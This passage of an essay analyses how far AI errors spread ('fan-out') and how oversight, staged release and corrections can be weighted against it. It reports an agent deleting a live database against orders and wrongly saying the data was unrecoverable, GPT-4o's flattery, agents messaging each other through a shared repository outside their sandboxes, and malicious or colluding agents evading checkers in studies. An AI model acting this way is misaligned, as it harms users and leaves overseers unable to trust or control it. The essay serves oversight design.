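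### Severe failures with a fan-out of 1

Some of the worst things an agent can do involve no copying. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database after he had told it to change nothing. The error had a fan-out of 1, since it involved one agent, one session and one database. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. If that had been true, a company could have lost everything it knew about its customers.

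Fan-out is the number of contexts that receive a copy, not the number of people harmed. An agent that shut down a hospital's computers would affect every patient, and a defender of the unifying claim might count those patients as fan-out. But then every large harm would have a large fan-out by definition, and the claim would be circular. It would also stop being useful, because preventing a single agent from shutting down a hospital requires restricting what the agent can do, and limits on copying don't do that.

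Some failures have no single error to copy. Neumann and Singh compare an AI supply chain to a blended soup, which may taste wrong even though each ingredient is fine. They also note that connected components can dampen or cancel each other's effects as well as amplify them.

### When sharing makes systems safer

Computer security specialists have had a similar argument. In 2003, Dan Geer and six colleagues published *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*, which argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk. Because most of the world's computers ran Windows, one attack could exploit a single flaw to spread through nearly all of them. Geer and his colleagues urged governments to encourage alternatives.

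In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider replied that this view was too simple. Many attacks exploit bad settings, and a uniform system is easier to set up safely because experts need to work out the right settings only once. For attacks on flaws in the software, they recommended automated diversity, in which each computer randomly rearranges its copy of a program in memory, so an attack that works on one copy often fails on another. In the formula, this lowers q and leaves F unchanged. Varying the prompts of a single AI model might do something similar, but the variety found in *Monoculture or Multiplicity* doesn't show that it would stop an attack.

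Diversity can also give an attacker more ways in. Suppose all of a company's computers run one system, which has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. If half of them switch to a second system with an independent 10% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that an attacker can disable every computer falls from 10% to 1%. But the chance that the attacker can get in somewhere rises from 10% to 19%. A company that fears a total shutdown should therefore prefer two systems, but a single system may be safer if every computer has access to the same secret, since an attacker could steal it by breaking into any of them.

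A shared component also lets one correction reach everyone, as when OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in about a day. But updates sent this way can also spread faults. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and staff had to repair many by hand because they could no longer start normally.

Shared components may also get more scrutiny. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that discrimination is easier to find and remove when one algorithm makes all the decisions. The hiring data only partly support this. Pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants overall, a ratio of 0.90. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The company's own researchers had looked at such totals and found no reason to investigate. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each job separately,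 they found significant ratios below 0.8 for Black applicants in 10.6% of jobs. Those jobs had received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The audit was possible because the jobs shared a single vendor, but it was outside researchers with access to the records who carried it out.

People sometimes want sameness in a model's answers. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) found in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* that models produce a narrower range of answers than their training data contains. This helps when a model writes efficient code more often than the programmers it learned from, but it does harm when a model writes only positive reviews of a book that readers disagreed about.

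### Reach compared with other risk factors

The cases below suggest that ranking AI failures by reach would not put the worst ones near the top, so fan-out is probably not the main thing that makes them serious. The last case is hypothetical.

| Failure | Reach | Harm in each context | How soon someone noticed | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | About 500 million weekly users | Usually slight, sometimes serious | Days | Yes, in about a day |
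| ChatGPT's goblins | A large share of its users | Almost none | Months | Only partly in the next model |
| Lemkin's deleted database | One session | Severe | Almost at once | Yes, from an earlier version |
| Backdoor in a popular checkpoint | Hundreds of descendants | Severe if someone triggers it | Possibly never | Not in copies already downloaded |

If we ranked these failures by reach alone, the goblins would come above the backdoor, and the deleted database would come last. Ranking only by severity would put the database above GPT-4o's flattery, even though the flattery may have led thousands of people into bad decisions.

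Detectability and autonomy overlap with fan-out more than they seem to. Errors that are hard to detect have a larger F because they keep reaching new contexts for longer. An agent that acts without asking for approval has a higher q because no person can intervene between what it reads and what it does. Reversibility instead determines how much harm remains after someone discovers the error. We can usually infer little about severity from the number of copies.

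The formula multiplies its terms, so halving any one of them halves the expected harm. But the terms that vary most widely matter more when comparing failures. Most measured adoption probabilities lie between a few per cent and 100%, while fan-out ranges from one to hundreds of millions, and severity from a $5 refund to a death. A ranking that leaves out either fan-out or severity can be wrong by a factor of a million, so both are worth estimating.

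### Cause, multiplier or separate category?

Existing frameworks classify spread differently. OWASP's list of risks for agents has an entry for cascading failures, separate from the faults that might start a cascade. Reid and colleagues list risk factors separately from failure modes, and they expect failures at "population scale" when agents operate on the open internet with no central authority. But they also count self-replicating agent populations among the failures, so spread appears as both a feature of the setting and a failure. Neumann and Singh want auditors to examine the interactions between components as well as test each one.

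Treating spread as a cause is misleading, because copying doesn't explain why the first note was wrong. Giving spread its own category makes it visible, but an incident such as a poisoned shared memory then belongs in two categories, and a total of the entries counts it twice. Most of the failures in earlier sections are most simply and accurately described as ordinary errors that spread widely.

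That description doesn't work when repetition creates a problem that a single copy would not have caused. Examples are the applicant with ten rejections and a false note that an assistant saves twice, so that the two copies seem to confirm each other. Multiplying the harm of one copy would underestimate the harm in both cases, so a risk assessment needs to assess the effects of repetition separately.

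## Should oversight effort be weighted by fan-out?

Fan-out may help people decide which parts of an AI system to check, even though it doesn't explain why AI systems make mistakes. Nobody can review everything, and Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as AI makes work cheap to produce, people's capacity to verify it becomes the scarce resource.

The case for weighting oversight by fan-out is that one check at the source protects every later copy. If the retailer corrects the refund note before any assistant reads it, no customer hears the incorrect 90-day figure. To get the same protection later, someone would have to check every conversation that uses the note.

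### What a check is worth

The harm that a check can be expected to prevent, per dollar spent, is

value = (error rate × chance of catching the error × A × harm per affected context) / cost

Here the error rate is the chance that the item is wrong, and A counts only the contexts that the error would affect after the check. If half of the contexts that would use a note have already used it, checking it now is worth half as much as checking it before any had.

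The table applies the formula to four checks at the retailer, with made-up figures.

| Item to check | Error rate | Chance of catching | A | Harm per context | Cost | Harm prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command that could delete the customer database | 0.1% | 80% | 1 | $100,000 | $2 | $40 |
| New note in the shared store | 1% | 80% | 600 | $5 | $2 | $12 |
| Update to the model behind every assistant | 5% | 10% | 20,000 | $5 | $1,000 | $0.50 |
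| New note in one assistant's private memory | 1% | 80% | 1 | $5 | $2 | $0.02 |

The two notes differ only in A, and checking the shared one is worth 600 times as much. But the most valuable check is on a command with an A of 1. The model update has by far the largest A, yet checking it ranks third because the check is expensive and usually misses the fault. Instead of spending more on this check, the retailer would do better to look for one that is cheaper or catches the fault more often.

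A false alarm can also affect many assistants at once. Suppose a reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of correct notes, and each of the 600 assistants that would have relied on a note then gives help worth 50 cents less. If 99% of notes are correct, the average loss per check is 0.99 × 0.05 × 600 × $0.50, or about $15, which cancels more than half of the $24 that the check saves. *BlindGuard* (2025), which tests a tool for isolating suspicious agents, reports a case in which the tool flagged a harmless agent at the centre of a team. Cutting off that agent's messages stopped it from passing information to the others.

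Developers can also reduce the error rate where A is largest, for example by giving the central role to the most capable model. In *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), teams with their strong agents at the hubs rather than the edges scored 1.5 points higher with 8 agents and 10.6 points higher with 50. The advantage shrank in networks with weak hubs and reversed in one test, although that reversal may be noise.

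### Dividing a fixed number of hours

A component with a hundred times the weight of another doesn't need a hundred times as much checking, because reviewers usually find more problems in the first hour of checking a component than in the tenth.

Let w be a component's weight, meaning its error rate × A × harm per context. Suppose that t hours of checking catch a share 1 − e^(−kt) of its errors, where k measures how quickly the reviewer finds them. If k is 1 per hour, the first hour catches 63% of the errors, the second catches 63% of what remains, and so on. After t hours, the expected harm left is

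w × e^(−kt)

and further checking reduces it at a rate of k × w × e^(−kt) per hour. In the best split, this rate is the same for every component that gets any time. If it weren't, the reviewer could prevent more harm by moving a few minutes from a component with a lower rate to one with a higher rate. When k is the same everywhere, the harm left must therefore also be the same, which gives

t = (1/k) × ln(w) + c

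where c is a constant that makes the hours add up to the total available.

For example, two components might have weights of 1,000 and 10, with a k of 1 per hour and 10 hours to divide between them. The logarithms of the weights are 6.9 and 2.3, which add up to 9.2. Splitting the remaining 0.8 hours equally gives the heavier component 7.3 hours and the lighter one 2.7. The next table compares this split with simpler rules, and includes results for a total of only 4 hours. Without any checking, the expected harm would be 1,010.

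| Rule | Harm left after 10 hours | Harm left after 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| All hours on the heavier component | 10.0 | 28.3 |
| Hours in proportion to weight | 9.1 | 28.7 |
| Equal hours | 6.8 | 136.7 |
| Best split | 1.3 | 28.3 |

With 10 hours, dividing the time in proportion to weight is worse than dividing it equally, because the lighter component gets only six minutes. With 4 hours, the best plan is to spend them all on the heavier component, because the lighter one is worth time only once the total exceeds ln(1,000/10), or about 4.6 hours. A company with very few reviewers should therefore concentrate them on its hubs, while a company with plenty should spread them much more evenly than in proportion to weight.

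This is a standard result in search theory, which, according to Richardson (1986), in *Search Theory*, began in the Second World War with work by Bernard Koopman and his colleagues on hunting submarines. Koopman (1953), in *The Optimum Distribution of Effort*, later applied the approach to dividing limited effort between any two related tasks. Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, derives the naval version. A target is in one of two areas, and a searcher on a random path finds it, if it is in the area searched, with probability

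1 − e^(−WL/S)

where W is the width the searcher can scan, L is the distance covered in that area and S is the area's size. The best amount of searching per square mile again rises with a logarithm, in this case of the chance that the target is in a given square mile. An area where that chance is too low gets no search at all. For AI oversight, a component's weight takes the place of that chance.

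*Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) pointed out that the exponential formula fits some kinds of search better than others. It may fit human reviewers badly because it assumes that their attention and skill stay constant. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop checking them closely, and cites evidence that long use of automation weakens the skills reviewers need. If k falls during a long shift, the seventh hour on a hub is less useful than the formula implies, and a fresh reviewer would be better.

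Faster reviews aren't necessarily more accurate either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people a new interface for checking the work of an agent that browses the web. The participants found errors faster than with the old interface, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A company that measured only time per review would have overestimated the improvement.

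### Sampling for Anthropic's training error

An error that affected three models exposed Claude's reasoning to reward code. Redwood Research estimates that a few hours spent reading 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code received would have uncovered the error when it affected the first two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

If 8% of samples contain the fault and the reader always recognises it, the chance of missing it in all 100 is

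0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02%

Anthropic's earlier bug exposed less than 0.01% of samples. The chance of catching a fault that affects 0.01% is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

For a 95% chance of catching each fault, a reader would need about 36 samples for the first and 30,000 for the second. A large fan-out makes both searches more worthwhile but doesn't make a rare fault easier to find.

These figures assume that the samples are spread over all of training. Redwood Research describes the 8% as a share of training episodes in one place and as a share of training environments (the sets of tasks and grading software) in another. If 8% of environments are faulty and an auditor takes ten samples from each of ten environments, the chance of missing the fault is 0.92¹⁰, or 43%, even with 100 samples in total. Whoever reads the samples also needs to know what to look for. Redwood suspects that miscommunication inside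 Anthropic may have contributed, since many groups were building environments and perhaps nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake.

For the rarer bug, which mostly affected the end of training, the same article suggests auditing the most influential parts more closely. If all the exposed samples had been in the last 1% of training, they would have made up about 1% of the samples there, and auditing 100 samples from that part would have had a 63% chance of catching the bug.

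An automated test could go further by changing only the model's reasoning in a sample and checking whether the reward changes. If it does, the reward code has access to the reasoning. Checking 30,000 samples this way should be much more practical than having someone read them. Redwood estimates that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

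### When nobody knows the fan-out

One objection to weighting is that people often learn an item's fan-out only after it has spread. Nobody can be sure which note in a new store will become popular, or how many developers will build on a checkpoint.

Rough estimates are often good enough, because hours depend on the logarithm of the weight. If the retailer in the 10-hour example overestimates the heavier component's weight tenfold, it spends 8.5 hours on that component and 1.5 on the other, and the remaining harm rises from 1.3 to 2.3.

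Overlooking a hub is much worse. Suppose the component with an estimated weight of 10 really has a weight of 1,000. The split of 7.3 and 2.7 hours would then leave a harm of 68, compared with 13.5 for an equal split and 906 for a split in proportion to the estimated weights. Search theorists deal with the same problem, and *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) distinguishes the chance of success that a searcher calculates from the true chance. The plan with the highest calculated chance may perform poorly if the searcher's beliefs are wrong.

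Companies can limit the damage by keeping some checks random, counting how often agents read each item, and updating the weights as the counts come in. A new item's direct fan-out can't exceed the number of agents with permission to read it.

Link count alone isn't enough to decide how much oversight an agent needs. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), researchers put a malicious agent in teams of six in which one central agent was linked to the other five. The attack succeeded 65% of the time when the malicious agent was at the centre and 24% when it was at the edge. The central position had five times as many links, but attacks from it succeeded only 2.7 times as often, probably because a message from the edge could still spread through the central agent.

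### Errors that people notice anyway

Widely copied errors may also need less checking because more people can notice them, as users did with GPT-4o's flattery. Suppose one affected customer in a thousand complains, and the retailer investigates after ten complaints. Any error then affects about 10,000 customers before the retailer investigates, whether that takes a day or a year. A larger daily reach therefore adds harm mainly while the retailer corrects the error.

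This is a good reason not to weight every error by its potential audience. But it applies only if the people affected can recognise the error and report it to someone who can fix it. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund may believe the assistant. The A in the formula should therefore be the number of contexts affected before someone corrects the error, which makes unnoticed errors in hubs a higher priority than obvious ones.

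### Severe errors in quiet places

Weighting by fan-out alone would leave Lemkin's database unprotected, since only one agent was working on it. The full formula does better because it includes the harm per context. But it requires an estimate of how often such disasters happen, and there is little experience to base one on. If the retailer estimated the chance of a wrong deletion at one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, the check at the top of the first table would be worth 40 cents per dollar instead of $40.

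For severe and irreversible harms, requiring a fixed minimum of checking is safer than relying on such estimates. Current guidance tends to support this approach. Reid and colleagues recommend human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or uncertain, and automated rules for low-risk, reversible ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that organisations using agents match human intervention to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action.

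Considering fan-out could fill a gap in this guidance. Saving a short note looks like a low-risk, reversible action, so an automated rule might allow it without approval. If a thousand assistants read the note, it may do more harm than many actions that require approval.

### Attackers and gamed scores

An attacker who knows that reviewers watch the hubs may target another component. The best split leaves the same expected harm in every component that gets any checking, about 0.67 in the 10-hour example. Components too light to get any time start with less than that. An attacker would therefore gain nothing by avoiding the hubs, as long as the weights reflect the harm that a planted error would do. If the retailer instead divides its hours in proportion to weight, the expected harm left is 0.05 in the heavier component and 9.1 in the lighter one, which makes the lighter one an obvious target.

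The checks within each component also have to be unpredictable. If a reviewer reads every tenth note, an attacker can use the other nine. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes a system that supervises personal assistants with randomly assigned checks, because an agent that games its supervision can avoid predictable ones.

People can game a fan-out score without meaning any harm. Suppose a company requires a review for any file that more than 100 agents read. A team in a hurry could replace a file that has 1,000 readers with 20 identical copies that have 50 readers each. No copy would need a review, but a mistake in the original would still reach 1,000 agents. The company could prevent this by adding up the readers of all copies with the same origin, which requires records of where each copy came from. An attacker could also inflate the scores of harmless notes by having agents read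 them repeatedly, which would keep reviewers busy. Counting distinct users instead of reads would make this harder.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

AI checkers may ease the shortage of reviewers, since a company can run as many as it can afford, but their value depends on whether they miss different errors.

Suppose one checker misses 20% of errors. If three such checkers err independently, only 0.8% of errors (0.2³) will get past all three. But if the three are copies of one model, and 15% of errors are of a kind that no copy recognises, about 15% will get past all three, and about 15% would get past a hundred copies. Pairing one checker with a different kind that catches only half of all errors, independently of the first, would cut the share missed from 20% to 10%.

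A shared blind spot also changes the best split of review hours. If reviewers can never find 15% of the errors in a component with a weight of 1,000, a harm of at least 150 remains however long they look. A different kind of check could reduce the harm from that component substantially, while more hours of the same review would achieve little.

Companies could easily overlook this when they plan their checks. The software in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* chooses the combination of checks that maximises

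1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃) × …

within a budget, where each s is the strength of one check. If the strengths are chances of catching an error, multiplying the chances of a miss is correct only when the misses are independent. For three copies of the checker above, the formula gives 99.2%, but the true figure is 85%. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence for this reason. Using a checker from another company may help less than expected, since models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer.

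A checker that reviews many components is a hub, because an error it can't recognise may go undetected in all of them. If oversight is weighted by fan-out, the checker should be among the first things a company tests. Reid and colleagues recommend inserting known errors into the work to measure whether human reviewers catch them, and the same test would work for AI checkers.

A compromised checker can be worse than none. In *MAS-Shield* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), teams of agents answered common-sense questions while one agent tried to mislead them. With no defence, the teams got 65% to 69% of the questions right. When the defence was a single judge and the attack included collusion between agents and judges, they got only 49% to 60% right. The sabotage was deliberate, so this doesn't show how much harm ordinary blind spots do.

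### How existing methods rank risks

Engineers have long ranked possible faults with failure mode and effects analysis. They list the ways each part could fail and rate each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. They then multiply the three ratings and deal with the highest scores first.

This method has no separate rating for fan-out. Engineers could count it as part of severity, but a ten-point scale can't represent a range from one context to hundreds of millions. If two failures both score 10, engineers can't tell from the scores which would reach more people.

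The method's detection rating is compatible with the value-of-checking formula because the two refer to different checks. The rating describes how well existing controls detect a failure, so errors that are hard to detect score higher. The formula describes how well a proposed new check would work, so a low chance of catching an error makes the check less valuable. A new check is most useful where existing controls miss errors that it would catch.

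A related problem arises for regulators who receive more reports about AI risks than they can investigate. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, simulated a supervisor with enough capacity for about half the work. They gave each report a priority of

log(1 + a × d)

where a is how easily people could encounter or exploit the risk, from 0 to 1, and d is the potential damage. The first term comes closest to fan-out, but it doesn't count how many people a risk would reach. When the supervisor handled high-priority reports first, the average potential damage of the reports it handled was 559, compared with 181 when it took them in order of arrival.

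The logarithm keeps extreme cases from dominating, and that may be a mistake. Under the policy, the supervisor chooses the reports that give the highest total priority within its capacity. A report with an a × d of 1,000 has a priority of 6.9, while three reports with an a × d of 10 each have a total priority of 7.2. If the single report took as much work as the other three together, the supervisor would choose the three and address an expected damage of 30 instead of 1,000. A logarithm makes sense for dividing hours, because each extra hour of work yields less, but it makes less sense when the supervisor either handles a report or doesn't.

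The simulation also illustrates a long-term risk of any weighting. As the supervisor concentrated on serious risks, which were mostly reported by experts, members of the public had less incentive to report, and problems such as poor content moderation came back. The researchers built the return of neglected problems into their model, so the simulation is not evidence that they would return in practice. A version of the policy that also favored variety covered more kinds of risk, but the reports it handled had a somewhat lower average damage of 458.

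### Tests on teams of agents

Two studies by overlapping groups of researchers come close to a direct test. *MAS-Shield* compared checking a team's most central agents with checking the same share of agents chosen at random. It measured centrality by how many links an agent has, how often it lies on the shortest path between others, and how close it is to the rest of the team. The main tests used six working agents, one of them malicious, and checked the most central 30%. The table gives the percentage of common-sense questions the teams answered correctly.

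| Team layout | No checks | Random agents checked | Central agents checked | All agents checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star (one agent linked to all others) | 68.7 | 85.7 | 90.8 | 91.1 |
| Chain | 67.9 | 87.7 | 90.6 | 91.0 |
| Tree | 65.3 | 86.4 | 89.3 | 90.2 |
| Ring | 65.4 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 87.4 |
| Every agent linked to every other | 68.8 | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.4 |

Choosing central agents helped most in the star, where one agent has far more links than the rest. It made almost no difference in the last two layouts, where all the agents are equally central. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found the same pattern when they protected the best-connected nodes in a network against infection. The benefit came partly from central agents' reach and partly from how the software followed up on errors. When a check found an error, the software also checked the agents that had supplied the information,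 so a check on a central agent could cover several others.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, included downstream reach explicitly. Their software records which outputs depend on which others and gives each output a weight:

weight = (rounds since the last check on the agent) × (1 + number of later outputs that depend on it)

It then places checks where they most reduce the total weight of unchecked work. A fifth of the agents were malicious. The next table gives scores out of 100 on logic questions and on a task in which agents develop research ideas.

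| Checks | Logic questions | Research ideas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3 | 37.7 |
| 40% of outputs, at random | 82.0 | 82.1 |
| 40% of outputs, by weight | 86.0 | 90.2 |
| All outputs | 89.3 | 89.7 |

Weighting checks by fan-out improved both scores with almost the same effort, but random checks alone provided 91% of the total improvement on the logic questions and 85% on the research task. Weighting added 4 points on logic, which is six questions out of 150, so some of that gain could be luck.

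The number of dependent outputs was also the less important part of the weight. On a third set of tasks, which tested coordination, removing it lowered the full method's score from 82.1 to 79.3, while removing the time since the last check lowered the score to 75.8. A company that can't measure fan-out could therefore get much of the benefit by making sure that no agent goes unchecked for long.

Besides taking more computing time, checking every output raised more false alarms. When no agent was malicious, the software raised them in 12% of the logic tasks and 16% of the research tasks, compared with 5% and 6% at the 40% setting.

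Both studies used planted attacks and AI checkers, and their teams had at most a few dozen agents. No published experiment seems to have compared weighted and unweighted checking of shared memories, training data or checkpoints, where one item can reach thousands of times as many contexts as another.

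## How can spread be limited, and can a copied error be recalled?

No matter how a company divides its reviewers' time, checks will miss some errors. The company can reduce the harm from those errors by limiting how far any error spreads before someone notices, or by trying to find and correct the copies afterward.

### Separating agents and stores

The most direct way to lower F is to let fewer contexts share the same material. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, review ways to do this, such as dividing memory into partitions and giving agents different levels of authority. They think these limits may stay effective longer than filters that look for suspicious text. In the experiment with 99 simulated users' passwords, splitting the memory by user was the only change that stopped agents from retrieving other users' entries.

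If the retailer divides its thousand assistants into ten groups, each with its own store of notes, a bad note reaches 100 assistants instead of 1,000. But ten notes also bring ten chances of an error, so the average number of misled assistants stays the same, as in the earlier comparison of shared and separate components. The average falls when separation ends unnecessary sharing, as it did with the passwords.

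Separation also keeps useful discoveries from spreading. If one assistant works out how to process a new kind of gift card, the other nine groups have to work it out for themselves. The loss can be large for agents that share a task. In Kim and colleagues' tests of team layouts, coordinated teams did much better than single agents at financial analysis. One overlooked connection can also undo the separation. OpenAI found that its agents had exchanged messages through a software repository that all their sandboxes used.

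An alternative is to leave agents connected and step in when something starts to spread. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strongly each agent influences the others through messages, memory, tools and actions. The software raises an alarm when this influence grows and begins to reinforce itself, and identifies the agents where the problem started and those that amplified it. It adds less than 1% to running time. However, the researchers designed it for attacks, and an ordinary mistake may not trigger the alarm. For example, assistants that all read and apply a wrong refund note use the store exactly as they would if the note were correct.

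### Expiry dates and limits on writing

An expiry date limits how long an error can reach new contexts. If 50 conversations a day use a note that expires after 14 days, one wrong note can affect at most 700 conversations. Without an expiry date, it could affect 18,250 in a year.

But each expired note needs a replacement. If every replacement has a 1% chance of being wrong, the retailer should expect about 183 affected conversations a year with or without expiry. The average falls only if the replacements are more reliable, for instance because the assistant rereads the policy page. If it copies the old note instead, the error persists with a new expiry date. There seems to be no published measurement of how much expiry dates reduce the spread of errors in agent memory.

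Restricting who can write to a hub reduces how often errors enter it, and everyone can still read it. However, correct notes also have to wait for approval. The retailer could reduce the effect of this delay by letting an assistant use a new note immediately in its private memory and copying the note to the shared store only after a review. Software can do some of the reviewing, as the defence tested in *From Spark to Fire* did for messages between agents.

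### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives an update to a small group first and expands the group only if nothing goes wrong. How large the first group should be depends on how rare a fault the developer wants to find. If a fault shows once in 1,000 uses, the chance of seeing it at least once in n uses is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which reaches 95% at about 3,000 uses. For any rare fault, the number is roughly three divided by the fault's rate, so a one-in-a-million fault needs about three million uses.

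Suppose the update will eventually have a million uses. If the developer releases it to everyone at once, the fault will cause about 1,000 failures. If the developer instead allows 3,000 uses, then 30,000, then the rest, and stops after any stage with a failure, the expected number is

3 + 0.05 × 30 = 4.5

The first stage produces three failures on average. There is a 5% chance that it produces none, in which case the developer goes on to the second stage. The chance of getting through both stages without a failure is negligible.

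CrowdStrike's update of July 2024 had no such stages. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new versions of its main software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent small data files for recognising new kinds of attack straight to customers, so that they could respond to threats quickly. CrowdStrike sent the faulty file at 04:09 UTC on July 19 and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had reached the 8.5 million computers that crashed, under 1% of all Windows machines according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

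Releasing the update to a few hundred computers first would almost certainly have exposed this fault, because the crashes were immediate and obvious. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the release stages the company has since added, with a waiting period at each, and new controls that let customers decide when to receive these files.

### What a first stage can miss

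The same analysis also shows a limit of staged release. CrowdStrike's software expected 21 inputs for this type of file but supplied only 20. Four earlier files of the same type caused no trouble because they accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never tried to read it. The July file was the first to require a particular value. Staged release of the four earlier files would not have revealed the mismatch, however many computers were in the first group. A backdoor in an AI model can go undetected in the same way, because a million ordinary conversations may never include the trigger.

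A short trial can also miss faults that take time to be noticed. If an assistant wrongly promises a 90-day refund period, the customer may discover the mistake only when returning something on day 60, long after a one-week trial would have ended.

Subtle faults are harder to catch because people see them without recognising them. If users report only one failure in ten, the first stage in the earlier example needs 30,000 uses instead of 3,000. If users like the fault, as many liked GPT-4o's flattery, a larger trial may not help.

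A small first stage can also hide contagion. Suppose an update makes agents accept a false claim as readily as those in the earlier example with an R of 1.2. If only a tenth of the agents have the update and the rest reject the claim, R is 0.12. The trial would show almost no spread, and the claim would start to spread widely only after the full release. A developer could avoid this by giving the update to a whole team of agents that mostly communicate with each other, instead of to a random tenth of all agents.

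### Using different models

The CrowdStrike file did not affect Mac or Linux computers, so organisations kept the services they ran on those computers. A retailer could get similar protection by running half its assistants on one company's model and half on another's. A flawed update to either model would then reach only half of them.

However, diversity protects only against errors in the part that differs. Both models would still read the same wrong refund note. Even when the fault is in a model, diversity protects only partly, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

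Testing and maintaining two models also costs money, and few developers seem prepared to switch between them. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied code changes developers made to replace models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were shutting down. In 94% of cases, developers had to edit the program itself, usually because it contained the model's name. Only 3% of the changes were in projects that already had software for switching between models. Replacing a model took a median of six new lines of code for simple applications, but nearly 700 for those that relied on a fine-tuned model.

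### Why corrections lag behind errors

An error needs only one route to spread, but a complete correction has to reach every copy. Suppose a wrong note has 20 copies and the retailer has a 95% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding them all is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

and on average one copy remains. If R is above 1, that copy may be enough to start the spread again. The correction also has no natural way to follow the error, because an assistant that has already used the wrong note has no reason to look at it again.

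CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. But many that had received it kept crashing before they could download the good version. GeekWire reported that the fix was to start each machine in a restricted mode and delete the file. By July 29, ten days after the faulty release, about 99% of the usual number of Windows computers running the software were back online.

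### Finding and deleting the copies

Deleting the original entry from a shared memory is easy, but other entries may already repeat it. If 600 conversations use the refund note and 5% of them lead to a new entry that repeats it, 30 wrong entries remain after the retailer deletes the note. A record of each entry's sources would let software find all 30. Without one, the retailer could search for "90 days", which would miss entries with different wording, or restore the memory to an earlier date, which would lose every good entry added since. Jing and colleagues note that undoing damage becomes much harder once agents share memory.

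Caches are simpler, because a company can empty one completely and lose only the cost of generating the answers again.

Good records can make a full correction possible. Xin and Abouelseoud discovered that a public dataset they had used to test semantic caches had the same placeholder sentence in place of all 150,000 answers. They knew which results depended on those answers, so they could replace every affected figure. After the correction, one method that had looked nearly useless turned out to be worse than doing nothing at most settings.

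For models, the best available record is often the description a developer posts with a checkpoint. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) found that reading these descriptions identified a model's parent almost as well as the best specialised method. Records of versions are poorer. According to *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024), 57% of major versions and 65% of minor ones were missing from their owners' repositories. A user who learns that version 2 has a flaw may be unable to find version 1 to compare it with or return to.

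Records also help only if people consult them. Nguyen and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in the code that loads models with known security flaws, and found none in which developers checked where the model came from. Software projects referred to 3,757 of the flagged models (22.1%), and more than 1,200 online applications used flagged models. Some developers may have written their code before the warnings appeared, so these figures do not measure how many ignored a warning.

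### Correcting a model's weights

An error that a model has learned can't be deleted like a single entry. The most dependable remedy is to remove the bad data and retrain from a checkpoint that predates it, but this can take months, and the next model may already have learned from the old data, as GPT-5.5 did with the goblins. Fine-tuning is faster but often shallow. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research finding that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over an ability, and that a little more training can bring the ability back. They favour filtering the data before training begins.

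Even a successful correction can disappear when a developer saves it. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) explains that developers who use LoRA typically train the extra weights at high precision, add them to the original weights and round the result. In BF16, a common format, the next number above 0.5 is about 0.5039, so rounding would undo a correction that changes a weight from 0.5 to 0.501. The paper warns that this can erase most of a small update, so developers should test the version they release as well as the one they trained.

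Correcting a parent leaves its existing descendants unchanged. Their developers would have to start again from the corrected parent, and even that might not be enough. In a fairness experiment, *AI Supply Chains* (2025) showed that further training could undo a property the parent's developer had deliberately built in. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a safety patch that works on fine-tuned models without training, which would make each repair easier. But the four small parent models in that study had about 2,700 recorded descendants, and someone would still have to apply the patch to each.

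### How often corrections reach the copies

Some of the best evidence comes from *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026), which searched public training datasets for errors that official bodies had already corrected. In a dataset of EU law, 1,989 of 2,082 testable passages (95.5%) still contained the error. The EU publishes its corrections as separate notices, and the dataset seems to include none of them. In a random sample of 100 of these errors, 46 affected the meaning, a number, the scope of a rule or something similarly serious. One French text gives the minimum time for keeping certain records as one year, but the correct minimum is two.

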